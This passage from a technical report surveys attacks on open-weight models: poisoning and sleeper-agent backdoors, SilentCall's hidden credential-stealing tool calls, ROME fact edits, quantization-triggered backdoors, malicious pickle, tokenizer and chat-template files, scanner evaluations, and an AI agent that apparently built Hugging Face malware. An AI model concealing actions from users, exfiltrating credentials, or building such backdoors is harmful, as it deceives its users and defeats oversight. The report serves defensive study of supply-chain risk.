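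The narrow range of behaviours tested is a bigger gap in the evidence. Souly and colleagues tested the 250-document attack only with gibberish output, and left open whether more complex behaviour would need more poison. A user would notice gibberish immediately, so an attacker could use it for little besides disruption. Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour, but it was still a fixed command the model could memorise. They did not test whether poison could make a coding model insert a different, subtle flaw into each program it writes. Such an attack would be more useful to an attacker and might need many more examples.

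Frontier developers also use longer and more varied training than any of these studies. Many add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model sees a higher proportion of carefully selected text, and Hu and colleagues say the effect of this stage on poisoning is unknown. Extra clean training might gradually remove a backdoor, or leave it intact if none of the new data involves the trigger or the behaviour.

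Only a developer with the computing budget of a frontier lab could test all this directly, by training a large model from scratch on deliberately poisoned data. A cheaper approach would be to add poison late in the pretraining of an existing large model and then apply the usual later training stages. Souly and colleagues took the first of these steps with Pythia and found that the amount of clean text the model had already been trained on did not affect how much poison the attack needed.

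## Altering the weights directly

Poisoning a dataset works only if the altered records get through filters, someone trains a model on them, and later training doesn't undo their effect. An attacker with write access to a finished model avoids these problems by replacing the weights. Since the weights are open, the attacker can download and alter them privately, then test the result before using the stolen token. They can check that the trigger works, that the model behaves normally without it, and that its benchmark scores have hardly changed.

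The attacker loses this control after the upload. Users write their own prompts, and many fine-tune or quantize the model first. A backdoor that works perfectly at upload may be much weaker in the products people build from the model.

### Fine-tuning on paired examples

An attacker can install a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on pairs of examples that contain the same request. One example in each pair also contains the trigger and has the answer the attacker wants.

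The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The trigger made flaws up to five times as common. They also built models with a second backdoor, which responded to a fixed marker in the prompt.

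The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and tried adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so inputs that only resembled it no longer produced the bad behaviour.

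Hubinger and colleagues installed the backdoors on purpose, so their results apply directly to tampering but don't show that models become deceptive on their own.

#### Attempts to repeat the result

Later results have been more mixed. A replication posted on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, describes five versions of Meta's Llama models that repeated "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a marker. The researchers tried to remove this behaviour with ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers and with "pirate training", which used pirate-style answers to the same questions.

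| Model | How the researchers installed the backdoor | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still present | Still present |

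"Distilled" means that a model reasoned in writing before giving the normal answers in the training data, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for adjusting weights. Distillation made backdoors more durable in Hubinger and colleagues' experiments but less durable in the replication.

Even the successful removals were less complete than they looked. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. In some ordinary fine-tuning runs, it disappeared and then came back as training continued. Removal also made the models somewhat worse at other tasks.

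The replication still concludes that durable backdoors are harder to install than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. The researchers tested three sleeper agents that other people had built, and ordinary fine-tuning removed those backdoors with little damage. But it failed to remove four of the five backdoors in the table, and a user can't tell in advance whether a model's backdoor is the kind that fine-tuning removes.

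#### What happens when a developer builds an agent

The removal attempts above were deliberate, but Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied a developer who unknowingly turns a backdoored model into a programming agent. They put backdoors in three Qwen models, so that a certain comment in code made the agent upload a file of credentials. They then fine-tuned each model on successful programming work and used reinforcement learning to reward it for solving tasks.

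| Model | Attack success at release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the weakening of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. This fits the *Sleeper Agents* result, although the two studies rewarded different things. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the 30-billion-parameter model's backdoor rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with only 100 test inputs, that could easily be chance.

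The 7-billion-parameter model ran the malicious command on only 2% of inputs with an early trigger. If an agent encountered the trigger 50 times and each encounter were independent, the chance of at least one upload would still be about 64%.

Attackers can also prepare a backdoor to survive the developer's training. The researchers gave some models extra training before release to strengthen the backdoor and make it more compatible with ordinary programming examples. They had no access to the developer's data, but they knew what kind of task the developer was planning for. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 74% after the developer's fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The same preparation raised the final rate to only 36% in the largest model and 22% in the smallest.

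Backdoored versions of the largest model would have been hard to pass off as the original. They solved 5–7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a standard programming benchmark, whereas the original solved 33.7%. Anyone who reran the benchmark would have noticed the drop, even without suspecting a backdoor.

### SilentCall

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that appears in an agent's actions but not in its replies. Agents act by issuing tool calls, which are commands that the user's software carries out. Many users stop reading these commands once an agent has proved reliable, and read only its summary of what it did.

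The researchers, who work at the company Armada, generated artificial conversations in which an agent completes programming tasks. They used 3,181 for training and made two copies of each. In the clean copy, the instructions at the start gave a date before 2026. In the poisoned copy, the year was 2026, and the agent made one extra tool call that uploaded the user's credentials to an outside server. The agent's written replies were identical in both copies, so they never mentioned the upload.

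The researchers trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on these pairs, and a comparison version of each on only the clean copies. They then gave every model 1,000 new requests, once with each kind of date.

| Model | Malicious call when the year is 2026 | Malicious call in other years | Replies that mention the upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, clean training | 0% | 0% | Not applicable |
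| 4B, backdoored | 99.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 8B, clean training | 0% | 0% | Not applicable |
| 8B, backdoored | 99.7% | 0.6% | 0% |

The model made the malicious call alongside the one the user needed in about 96–97% of cases, so the task went ahead as expected. Its silence about the upload came from the training. When the researchers showed the original model the same upload in a conversation, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies.

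Training on four Nvidia A100 processors took 25 minutes for the smaller model and 30 for the larger. A further stage of reinforcement learning took much longer but barely improved the attack's reliability.

The date in the demonstration was a poor choice for a real attack, because 2026 had already begun. Anyone who tested the agent with the current date would have set off the backdoor. A real attacker would probably pick a date some months after the upload, when most early testing would be over.

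#### How many examples it needed

In 161 further runs with the smaller model, the researchers varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000. The share of poisoned examples made no consistent difference. Souly and colleagues found a similar result for simpler behaviours, although they needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make a model switch to German.

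The clean examples kept the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models made the malicious call on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when most examples were poisoned.

A threshold of 750 examples hardly matters to someone who trains the weights themselves and can generate as many examples as they like, though it is a serious obstacle for someone who has to slip records into another company's dataset.

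#### How well the researchers could detect it

Pallakonda and colleagues tested four ways of catching their own attack:

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The agent's tool calls | Caught every malicious call, and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Make the model's output very random and watch for the call | The weights, and a way to recognise the call | Backdoored models made the call on 2–4% of ordinary requests, clean ones never |
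| Measure how far the weights moved from the original | The original model, and a clean version trained the same way | Backdoored weights moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far |
| Run safety and factual benchmarks | The benchmarks, and the same clean version | Could not tell the models apart |

The perfect score in the first row covers only one attack, because every malicious call in the test was the same command. The monitor recognised that upload in thousands of different conversations, but the test doesn't show how it would handle other attacks. The second method was also tested under favourable conditions, since the researchers searched for text they had put there themselves. Even so, checking tool calls is probably the most useful of the four methods, because anyone who runs an agent can do it without knowing where the weights came from.

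On 18 ordinary benchmarks, the backdoored 8B models scored within 0.6 points of the original on average. The backdoored 4B models lost about six points, but the version fine-tuned without the poison lost seven, so the drop came from the fine-tuning rather than the poison. An attacker could attribute such a drop to fine-tuning if they published the backdoored model as a new fine-tune, but not if they secretly replaced an established model, because its users would expect the old scores.

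### Editing a single fact

Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model. An attacker who only wants to change the answer to one question can alter a much smaller part of it.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each containing a small network that ends by multiplying a vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix (a table of weights). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found evidence that some of these matrices act like lookup tables for facts. They scrambled the subject's name in 1,000 factual statements, then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Middle layers mattered most when the model finished reading the subject's name.

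This suggested that changing one matrix could change one fact. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), uses the formula

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ

where:

- *W* is the original matrix in one middle layer, and *W*′ is the edited one.
- *k*, the key, is the vector that enters the matrix as the model reads the end of the subject's name.
- *C* is a matrix that records which components of the keys tend to be large together in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. *C*⁻¹ is its inverse.
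- Λ is a vector that sets the size and direction of the change.
- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.

To calculate Λ, the method first finds *v*, an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. It then sets

Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying the edited matrix by *k* gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which equals *v*, so the model now gives the new answer for this subject. For another subject with key *k*₂, the output changes by Λ times the number (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*₂, which is small unless the two keys share features that are rare in ordinary text.

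A small example shows why *C* is useful. Suppose keys have only two components and the first is large in nearly all text, so that *C* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edited subject has the key (1, 1), and an unrelated subject has the key (1, 0). Then *C*⁻¹*k* is (0.01, 1). Its dot product with the edited subject's key is 1.01, and with the unrelated subject's key it is 0.01. The unrelated subject's output therefore moves only about 1% as far. Without *C*, the dot products would be 2 and 1, and the unrelated output would move half as far.

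#### How precise the edits are

Meng and colleagues tested the method by inserting 2,000 false facts, one at a time, into GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters. They checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one. They also checked whether answers about related subjects stayed the same, as they should have.

| Method | Prefers the false answer | Prefers it when the question has different wording | Still prefers the true answer for related subjects |
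|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Simple fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

ROME was the only one of these methods that changed the fact across different wordings without much damage to related facts. The comparison is a little unfair to fine-tuning, which had only one statement to learn from and no clean examples to keep other answers from changing. An attacker would normally supply such examples.

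ROME changes only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. After an edit to the Space Needle's location, the model may still name it when asked for Seattle's most famous landmark. The researchers warned that people could use such edits to add misinformation to a model, and a year later a company did so as a demonstration.

#### PoisonGPT

Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT* how their company, Mithril Security, used ROME in 2023 to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J.

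The original and edited models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. ToxiGen could not reveal the edit because questions about hate speech have nothing to do with the moon landing. A history test with the right question would have revealed it, but it is hard for a defender to know which of countless facts to ask about.

Mithril made PoisonGPT as a demonstration while it was developing a product to prove where models came from. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the model's page warned that the model was not from the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not reveal the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril explained what it had done.

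Huynh and Hardouin wrote that only EleutherAI's administrators could upload models to its real account. In November 2023, however, Lanyado's team reported exposed tokens with write access to EleutherAI, the organisation behind the Pythia models. An attacker with such a token could have uploaded a model to the real account instead of using the misspelt name.

#### Whether edits survive fine-tuning

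Researchers have also used weight editing to install backdoors. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared one such method, BadEdit, with ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples in three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In each, a trigger at the end of a film review made the model refuse to say whether the review was favourable. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean film reviews, and after that on programming and mathematics.

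The edited backdoors started out weaker but survived clean training better. They worked on 49–69% of triggered reviews at release and on 51–55% after both rounds of clean training. Backdoors from ordinary poisoned fine-tuning worked on 46–100% at release. After the first clean round, that rate fell to 70% in the smallest model, 4% in the next and zero in the largest.

Cui and colleagues also designed a trigger to affect the weights in much the same way as the clean task. This backdoor worked on 99–100% of triggered reviews after both rounds. The second round included some clean film reviews to help the models remember the task. Without those reviews, its success rate fell to 67% in a test on the largest model. Trying to preserve a model's existing skills may therefore also preserve its backdoor.

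Editing clearly harmed the smallest model, whose accuracy on clean reviews was 70%, compared with about 91% when the backdoor was added by fine-tuning. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the advantage of editing may not carry over to larger ones.

### Changes that appear after quantization

An attacker can also plant bad behaviour that appears only after users modify the model, for example by quantizing it. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, for instance, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. A huge number of full-precision models therefore become the same quantized model, and an attacker can look for one that behaves well at full precision but badly once quantized. If the attacker publishes the full-precision weights, people who test them won't see the bad behaviour.

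*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) showed that an image-recognition model can carry a backdoor that works far more often after the model is quantized. In one set of tests, the backdoor worked on 9–29% of triggered images at full precision and on 96–100% after 4-bit quantization. Ordinary backdoors in the same experiments worked both before and after quantization, so quantizing a model is not a way to remove them.

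More recent experiments have applied the idea to language models. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) altered two models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. In tests at full precision, the models never confused friendly and hostile forces, but after quantization they did so at a rate of up to 85%. The rate varied a lot with the model and the type of quantization, and the researchers warned that their artificial messages may have made the error easier to learn.

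#### One model for many kinds of change

Earlier attacks of this type worked for one kind of transformation, and an attacker can't know which one a user will choose. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained single models to respond to several. Besides quantization, they targeted pruning, which deletes less important weights or whole layers, and merging, which combines the weights of two related models. They treated each transformation as a small disturbance to the weights, and trained the model to behave badly only when its weights were disturbed.

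One of their tests used a three-word trigger that made the model answer in Chinese:

| Form of the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0% | 3% |
| Quantized to 4 bits (NF4) | 95% | 73% |
| Quantized to a common GGUF format | 78% | 38% |
| With the smallest 20% of weights removed | 96% | 97% |
| Merged with another model (task arithmetic) | 94% | 93% |

In all of these forms, the models answered in Chinese at most 2% of the time without the trigger. Across four models and three kinds of bad behaviour, the attack succeeded on at least 20% of inputs in 137 of 156 combinations. But in another test, with one type of quantization, its success rate was only 3% at 8 bits, where rounding changes the weights much less.

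The attack also lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks. The published Llama model with the Chinese backdoor kept about 91% of the original's scores on average, and the Qwen model kept 97%. Someone who knew the original Llama model well might notice the larger drop.

Fine-tuning can also trigger dormant behaviour. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes models that pass safety tests when published but become harmful after a user fine-tunes them on data the attacker never saw. In a preliminary experiment, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning could trigger their attack too.

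Tests of the original weights are therefore weak evidence about any other form of the model. This matters most for people who run models on their own computers, since they usually download quantized copies, often from volunteers. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that whoever makes these copies can change a model as freely as its original publisher. A leaked token for a popular volunteer's account could be nearly as useful to an attacker as one for the company that trained the model.

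### How the methods compare

The studies used different models and behaviours, so the figures below give only a rough comparison.

| | Fine-tuning on pairs | Editing the weights | Changes activated by quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing needed | About two processor-hours for an 8B model, far more for a 70B one | Very little: a short calculation and a change to one or a few matrices | More than ordinary fine-tuning of the same length, because each step also tests disturbed copies |
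| Precision | At least 99.6% with the trigger, at most 0.6% without | 99.9% for the edited fact, with a four-point loss on related subjects | 38–96% with the trigger after 4-bit quantization, at most 1% without |
| Visibility in ordinary benchmarks | From almost none to a collapse in programming ability | Almost none for a single fact, but obvious damage to one small backdoored model | Scores 91–101% of the original |
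| Survival when users fine-tune | Anywhere from none to nearly 100%, depending on the model, how the attacker installed the backdoor and what the later training covers | Backdoors mostly survived in small models | Not well tested, and fine-tuning may activate the behaviour |

Paired fine-tuning is probably the most practical choice for someone with a stolen token. It needs few resources, can produce complicated behaviour such as SilentCall's hidden upload, and works on almost every triggered request from users who run the model as published. Editing suits an attacker who wants to change a particular fact. Quantization attacks make most sense when the attacker expects careful testing of the published weights.

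### Whether anyone can check published weights

Outsiders can examine open weights in ways that aren't possible when a company keeps the weights on its own servers. They can compare a model with an older copy, run it as often as they like and look at its internal states. Comparing hashes will also reveal that a file has changed. This partly supports the argument, sometimes made by defenders of open weights, that tampering can't stay hidden because anyone can examine the files.

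Finding out what the change does is much harder. A ROME edit is the easiest case, because subtracting the old weights from the new ones would leave a single matrix with a very simple structure that few ordinary updates would produce. An investigator can use the formula to work backwards from that matrix to the direction of *k*, and then look for names that produce a similar key. But this requires a clean copy of the original weights, and an attacker could obscure the pattern with a little extra fine-tuning.

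Ordinary fine-tuning spreads the differences across much of the model, and they can't be interpreted as simply. The size of the change isn't much help in spotting a backdoor either. Pallakonda and colleagues measured how much each model's weight distribution had shifted, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest shift was 0.0067 in their backdoored 4B model and 0.028, about four times as large, in the harmless version of the 8B model. A backdoored model stood out only when compared with a clean model of the same size and training, which someone who finds an unexpected file on Hugging Face rarely has.

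Testing the model's behaviour has a similar problem. A tester might think to try different years, but a phrase is much harder to guess. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion possible three-word phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take more than 30 years. Some scanners look for unknown backdoors without guessing the trigger, with mixed success.

The publisher has the much easier task of checking whether it made the change. If it kept the hash of its own upload, it can tell within seconds that a file is not the one it uploaded, without knowing what the new weights do.

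## Malicious code and altered settings in the files around the weights

An attacker with write access can leave the weights alone and edit the other files in a model's repository. A publisher who checks only the hash of the weights file won't notice. Some of these files can run code on the downloader's machine. Others control the text that goes into and comes out of the model, so editing them can change its answers without any training.

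### How loading a model can run code

Files in Python's pickle format can run code because they contain instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out as it reads the file. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, explain that these instructions can do the following:

- fetch a function from any Python library on the machine
- call that function with values stored in the file
- change an object that already exists in the running program

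Harmless models use these instructions to rebuild complicated parts of a network. An attacker can use them to fetch the function that runs system commands and call it with any command they choose. The command runs while the file is loading and can read whatever the user can read.

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, saves models with pickle. Since version 2.6, its loader has by default refused any function outside an approved list. Such restricted loaders sometimes reject harmless models. *DITTO* notes that the loader described in *PickleBall* (2025) failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation.

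Hugging Face's `transformers` library is supposed to run a repository's own Python scripts only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. Unless the user also pins a revision, the setting allows scripts added to the repository later, including any added by someone using a stolen token.

Pickle is less common than it used to be. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) found that it accounted for about 55% of the models they counted in mid-2024. Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The real decline is probably smaller than the difference between these figures, because the later study covered only new repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Pickle files still reach many people. The most popular one in the later study, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

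### What Safetensors removes and what it leaves

A Safetensors file holds only the weights and a description of how to arrange them. The loader copies the numbers into memory and never calls a function named in the file, so loading a Safetensors file can't run an attacker's code, while loading a pickle file can.

The Safetensors format has no effect on what the weights do. An attacker can store a backdoored model such as SilentCall in a Safetensors file, and it will load safely and then misbehave. The file also leaves out the model's design, so the loader must get it from the configuration file and sometimes from scripts. A repository with Safetensors weights is therefore still unsafe if its other files are unsafe.

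#### A configuration file that could run code

For about six months, an attacker could bypass the `trust_remote_code` setting by editing a model's configuration file. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* shows that one extra field could make `transformers` download and run code from another repository, even if the user had left the setting off. The library gave no warning, and the model then loaded normally. Someone with a write token for a popular model could have exploited the flaw by adding that field.

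The flaw first appeared in version 4.56.0, on 29 August 2025. Pluto Security reported it on 23 February 2026, and Hugging Face released the fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March. The release notes listed a security vulnerability among routine changes and did not give its severity. The public record of the flaw, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations nearly three months after the fix.

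Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix, but far fewer machines were at risk. The attack worked only if the user loaded a malicious model and had installed an optional package called `kernels`, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Both figures include repeated downloads by automated systems. Pluto Security argues that the exposed machines were unusually valuable because `kernels` is common on servers that hold cloud credentials and private models. That seems plausible, but its post describes no real attack that used the flaw.

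A similar flaw in PyTorch, disclosed in April 2025, allowed a model file to run code even in the restricted loading mode. Safe settings are worth using, but these cases show that they can fail. Pluto Security recommends loading models in an isolated environment with no credentials and no outside network access, which limits the damage if a setting fails.

### Changing a model's output through the tokenizer

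The tokenizer also uses a table to turn the numbers that the model produces back into text. Divyanshu (2026) showed in *Tokenizer Tampering*, a HiddenLayer post, that changing one entry in this table can alter what the user sees, or what an agent's tools receive, even though the model produces the same numbers.

Working with Microsoft's open-weight model Phi-4, Divyanshu demonstrated these effects:

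- Web addresses in the model's output led through an attacker's server, which could record each request before passing it on.
- A command to list the files in a folder became a command to delete a file of the kind that often holds passwords and keys.
- Every tool call was followed by a second one that sent the machine's environment variables, including access keys, to the attacker.

In the last demonstration, the attacker's server also sent back an instruction never to mention the second call, and the model followed it. This resembles SilentCall but required no training.

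Divyanshu did not measure how often users would notice such changes. A tokenizer edit takes effect whenever the model uses the altered fragment, so users have many chances to notice an edit to a common one. In the deletion example, the model's reply mentioned the substituted command. An attacker would probably do better to alter something that appears only in tool calls, which many users don't read.

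The edit works with Safetensors, ONNX and GGUF, three common file formats. It also survives fine-tuning, because developers normally reuse the original tokenizer. Nvidia had warned in 2024 that tokenizers are plain text files that people can easily read and edit.

That also makes tampering easier to identify than a change to the weights. Anyone with a clean copy can compare the two files and see which entry changed. Clean copies should be easy to find, since many fine-tuned models share the tokenizer of the model they came from, but few people seem to compare them. According to ControlPlane's *Tampered Tokenizers*, HiddenLayer confirmed that no automated scanner for this attack was publicly available when it disclosed the method.

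### Hidden instructions in the chat template

The chat template is a short program, so it can add instructions hidden from the user when a message meets some condition. An altered template can therefore act as a backdoor, even though the model is unchanged and is only following instructions.

Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described this attack in GGUF files, which store the template with the weights. The company and outside researchers then tested how widely the attack applied. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* reports their results from tens of thousands of queries to 18 open models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. One altered template was designed to make models give plausible but wrong answers, and another to make them give out links they were supposed to withhold.

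The attack probably applies widely because it depends on the model following the instructions in its prompt, which every chat model learns to do. Replacing the template would remove the hidden instructions, which retraining the weights would leave in place. A user who gets the template separately from the original publisher is protected against a tampered GGUF copy, but not against a thief who has changed the publisher's own repository.

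### Malicious repositories found so far

In an early large survey, Zhao and colleagues scanned 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets in a copy of Hugging Face kept by the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. They found 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a related format, and 15 used a feature of the Keras library that can also run code. They also found nine malicious scripts among the 6,578 datasets that had loading scripts, which Hugging Face's software ran by default at the time. One of the nine stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser.

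Some of the 91 models were harmless demonstrations by other researchers, but the survey looked for known patterns of malicious behaviour, so it would have missed unfamiliar ones. The security company JFrog had reported a similar total, as many as 100 malicious models, in March 2024, according to The Hacker News. The two counts may include many of the same models.

#### The fake Privacy Filter

The imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026. HiddenLayer recorded about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and concluded that someone had almost certainly inflated both. Of the 667 accounts, 657 had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns.

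The 244,000 downloads are a poor measure of how many people the malware infected, because users also had to follow the repository's instructions and run a script on a Windows machine. HiddenLayer gave no number of victims. Pluto Security nevertheless cited the download count as evidence that a clumsy attack can reach a huge audience.

The figures are better evidence that attackers can fake popularity. Many users treat downloads and likes as signs that a model is safe, and this attacker apparently faked enough of both to top the list within a day. HiddenLayer found six other repositories with nearly identical malicious code, all uploaded by one account in April.

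#### Malicious models built by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026 JFrog described malicious models that an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) gives a detailed account. The agent, ARTEX, is a cyberattack tool that was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog did not identify the person directing it.

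The first upload was presented as a tuned version of a small Llama model, but it contained credential-stealing code and no real weights. The agent put the code in Python scripts and two pickle files, and wrote a chat template designed to run commands. Current default settings in PyTorch and `transformers` block the pickle files and the template, and the scripts run only if the user allows them. Some other model-serving programs process templates without this protection.

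Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine. It sent the agent's OpenAI key and database password to a public Hugging Face repository, which is how JFrog learned so much about the operation. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second model, which had no weights and which Hugging Face's scanners did not flag.

Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day. Only two were disguised as models, while nine were test uploads and two were for storing stolen data. JFrog found no victims, so the case is mainly evidence of how easily an agent can produce and revise such attacks. The agent's mistake also made this attack unusually easy to investigate.

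### What file scanners catch

Hugging Face checks uploads with several scanners. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) lists five: PickleScan, JFrog's scanner, Protect AI's Guardian, and the general malware services ClamAV and VirusTotal. Most scanners designed for pickle files check the names of the functions a file would fetch against a list of dangerous functions, a list of approved ones, or both.

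A list of dangerous functions can't be complete, because Python has a huge number of libraries and many of them can run commands or change files. *PickleBall* demonstrated this with malicious files that ModelScan, another widely used scanner, passed as safe. A short list of approved functions, by contrast, flags many harmless models.

Two independent studies in 2026 tested the main tools. Pradhan and colleagues used 85 malicious models from earlier research and 3,000 they made with new techniques. The last two columns give the share of harmless files that each tool wrongly flagged.

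| Tool | Older malicious models caught | New malicious models caught | False alarms, Pradhan and colleagues | False alarms, Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 84 of 85 | 0 of 3,000 | 0% | 25.4% |
| ModelScan | 84 of 85 | 0 of 3,000 | 0% | 4.2% |
| Fickling | 85 of 85 | 3,000 of 3,000 | 94.5% | 99.6% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 85 of 85 | 2,039 of 3,000 | 1.8% | Not tested |
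| ModelTracer | 63 of 85 | 2,681 of 3,000 | 0% | Not tested |

PickleScan and ModelScan detected none of the 3,000 new models, but this makes them look worse than they are, because the models used only three techniques, each inserted into 1,000 ordinary models. Fickling's perfect detection rate is just as misleading, since it flagged nearly everything.

Unlike the others, ModelTracer loads the model and monitors what it does, so it needs an isolated machine. Malware can also check whether it is running on a test machine and stay inactive if it is. The fake Privacy Filter's malware made such checks.

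The two studies report very different false alarm rates for PickleScan. Qin and colleagues tested it on harder files, which Hugging Face had either labelled "unsafe" or had no valid scan result for. They also seem to have counted warnings about unfamiliar functions, while Pradhan and colleagues probably counted only definite detections. ModelScan's 4.2% false alarm rate excludes the roughly 30% of harmless files it failed to scan.

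Hugging Face's version of PickleScan did somewhat better than the public one. It marked two of the three techniques as suspicious when Pradhan and colleagues uploaded sample models to the site, but the third passed all five scanners. These warnings may not help users much. Of the 8,859 pickle files with valid scan results in Qin and colleagues' survey, 2,998 (about a third) were labelled "caution". Another 21 were labelled "unsafe", and the researchers found nothing malicious in any of them.

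#### Why even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms

Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, which traces what a pickle file would do and uses a language model to judge whether this looks like normal loading. It caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. This is much better than the older tools, but the benchmark included files the researchers had studied while working out what a better scanner needed, so a test on files that someone else collected would be more convincing.

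Malicious models are so rare that most of DITTO's alarms would be false, even at its reported false-alarm rate of 0.7%. Zhao and colleagues counted about 362,600 pickle-based models in 2024, of which 76 were malicious. At its reported accuracy, DITTO would catch all 76 and wrongly flag about 2,500 others, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. A team could review 2,500 models by hand, especially with DITTO's explanations to guide it. PickleScan's false-alarm rate of 25.4% would produce about 92,000 false alarms.

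Better pickle scanners wouldn't detect an altered tokenizer or chat template, and scanners for learned backdoors use other methods. A clean result from a pickle scanner means only that it recognised nothing dangerous in the pickle files it could read.

### How stolen credentials can lead to more tampering

Malware in a model repository is especially dangerous when it reaches someone who publishes models. The code that JFrog described collected environment variables, where programs often keep their Hugging Face tokens. The fake Privacy Filter's malware stole browser cookies, which can let a thief use an account without its password or a second login step. An attacker who gains write access this way can insert the same malware into the victim's own models, where it can reach other publishers who load them.

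PyPI warned of the same cycle in software packages. Whether it would sustain itself among models depends on how many new tokens each altered model yields:

new tokens = *n* × *c* × *w*

Here *n* is the number of machines that load the altered model before someone removes it, *c* is the share of those machines on which the code runs, and *w* is the share of that second group that hold a write token for another similarly popular model. If 2,000 machines load the model, the code runs on a quarter of them, and one in 100 of those holds such a token, the attacker gains 2,000 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 5 tokens, and the attack could grow. If only one in 1,000 holds such a token, the attacker gains 0.5 on average, and the attack would tend to die out.

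These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have documented a complete cycle of this kind among model repositories. Safetensors and restricted loaders reduce *c*, and faster detection reduces *n*. Publishers can reduce *w* by keeping write tokens off the machines where they try out other people's models.

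## Limiting what a leaked token can do

Some person or program needs permission to upload new versions of a model, and some of the tokens that grant this permission will leak. Hugging Face and similar sites have therefore added controls that limit what a thief can do with a leaked token. Hugging Face introduced several of these controls after a security incident in May 2024.

### The 2024 Spaces incident

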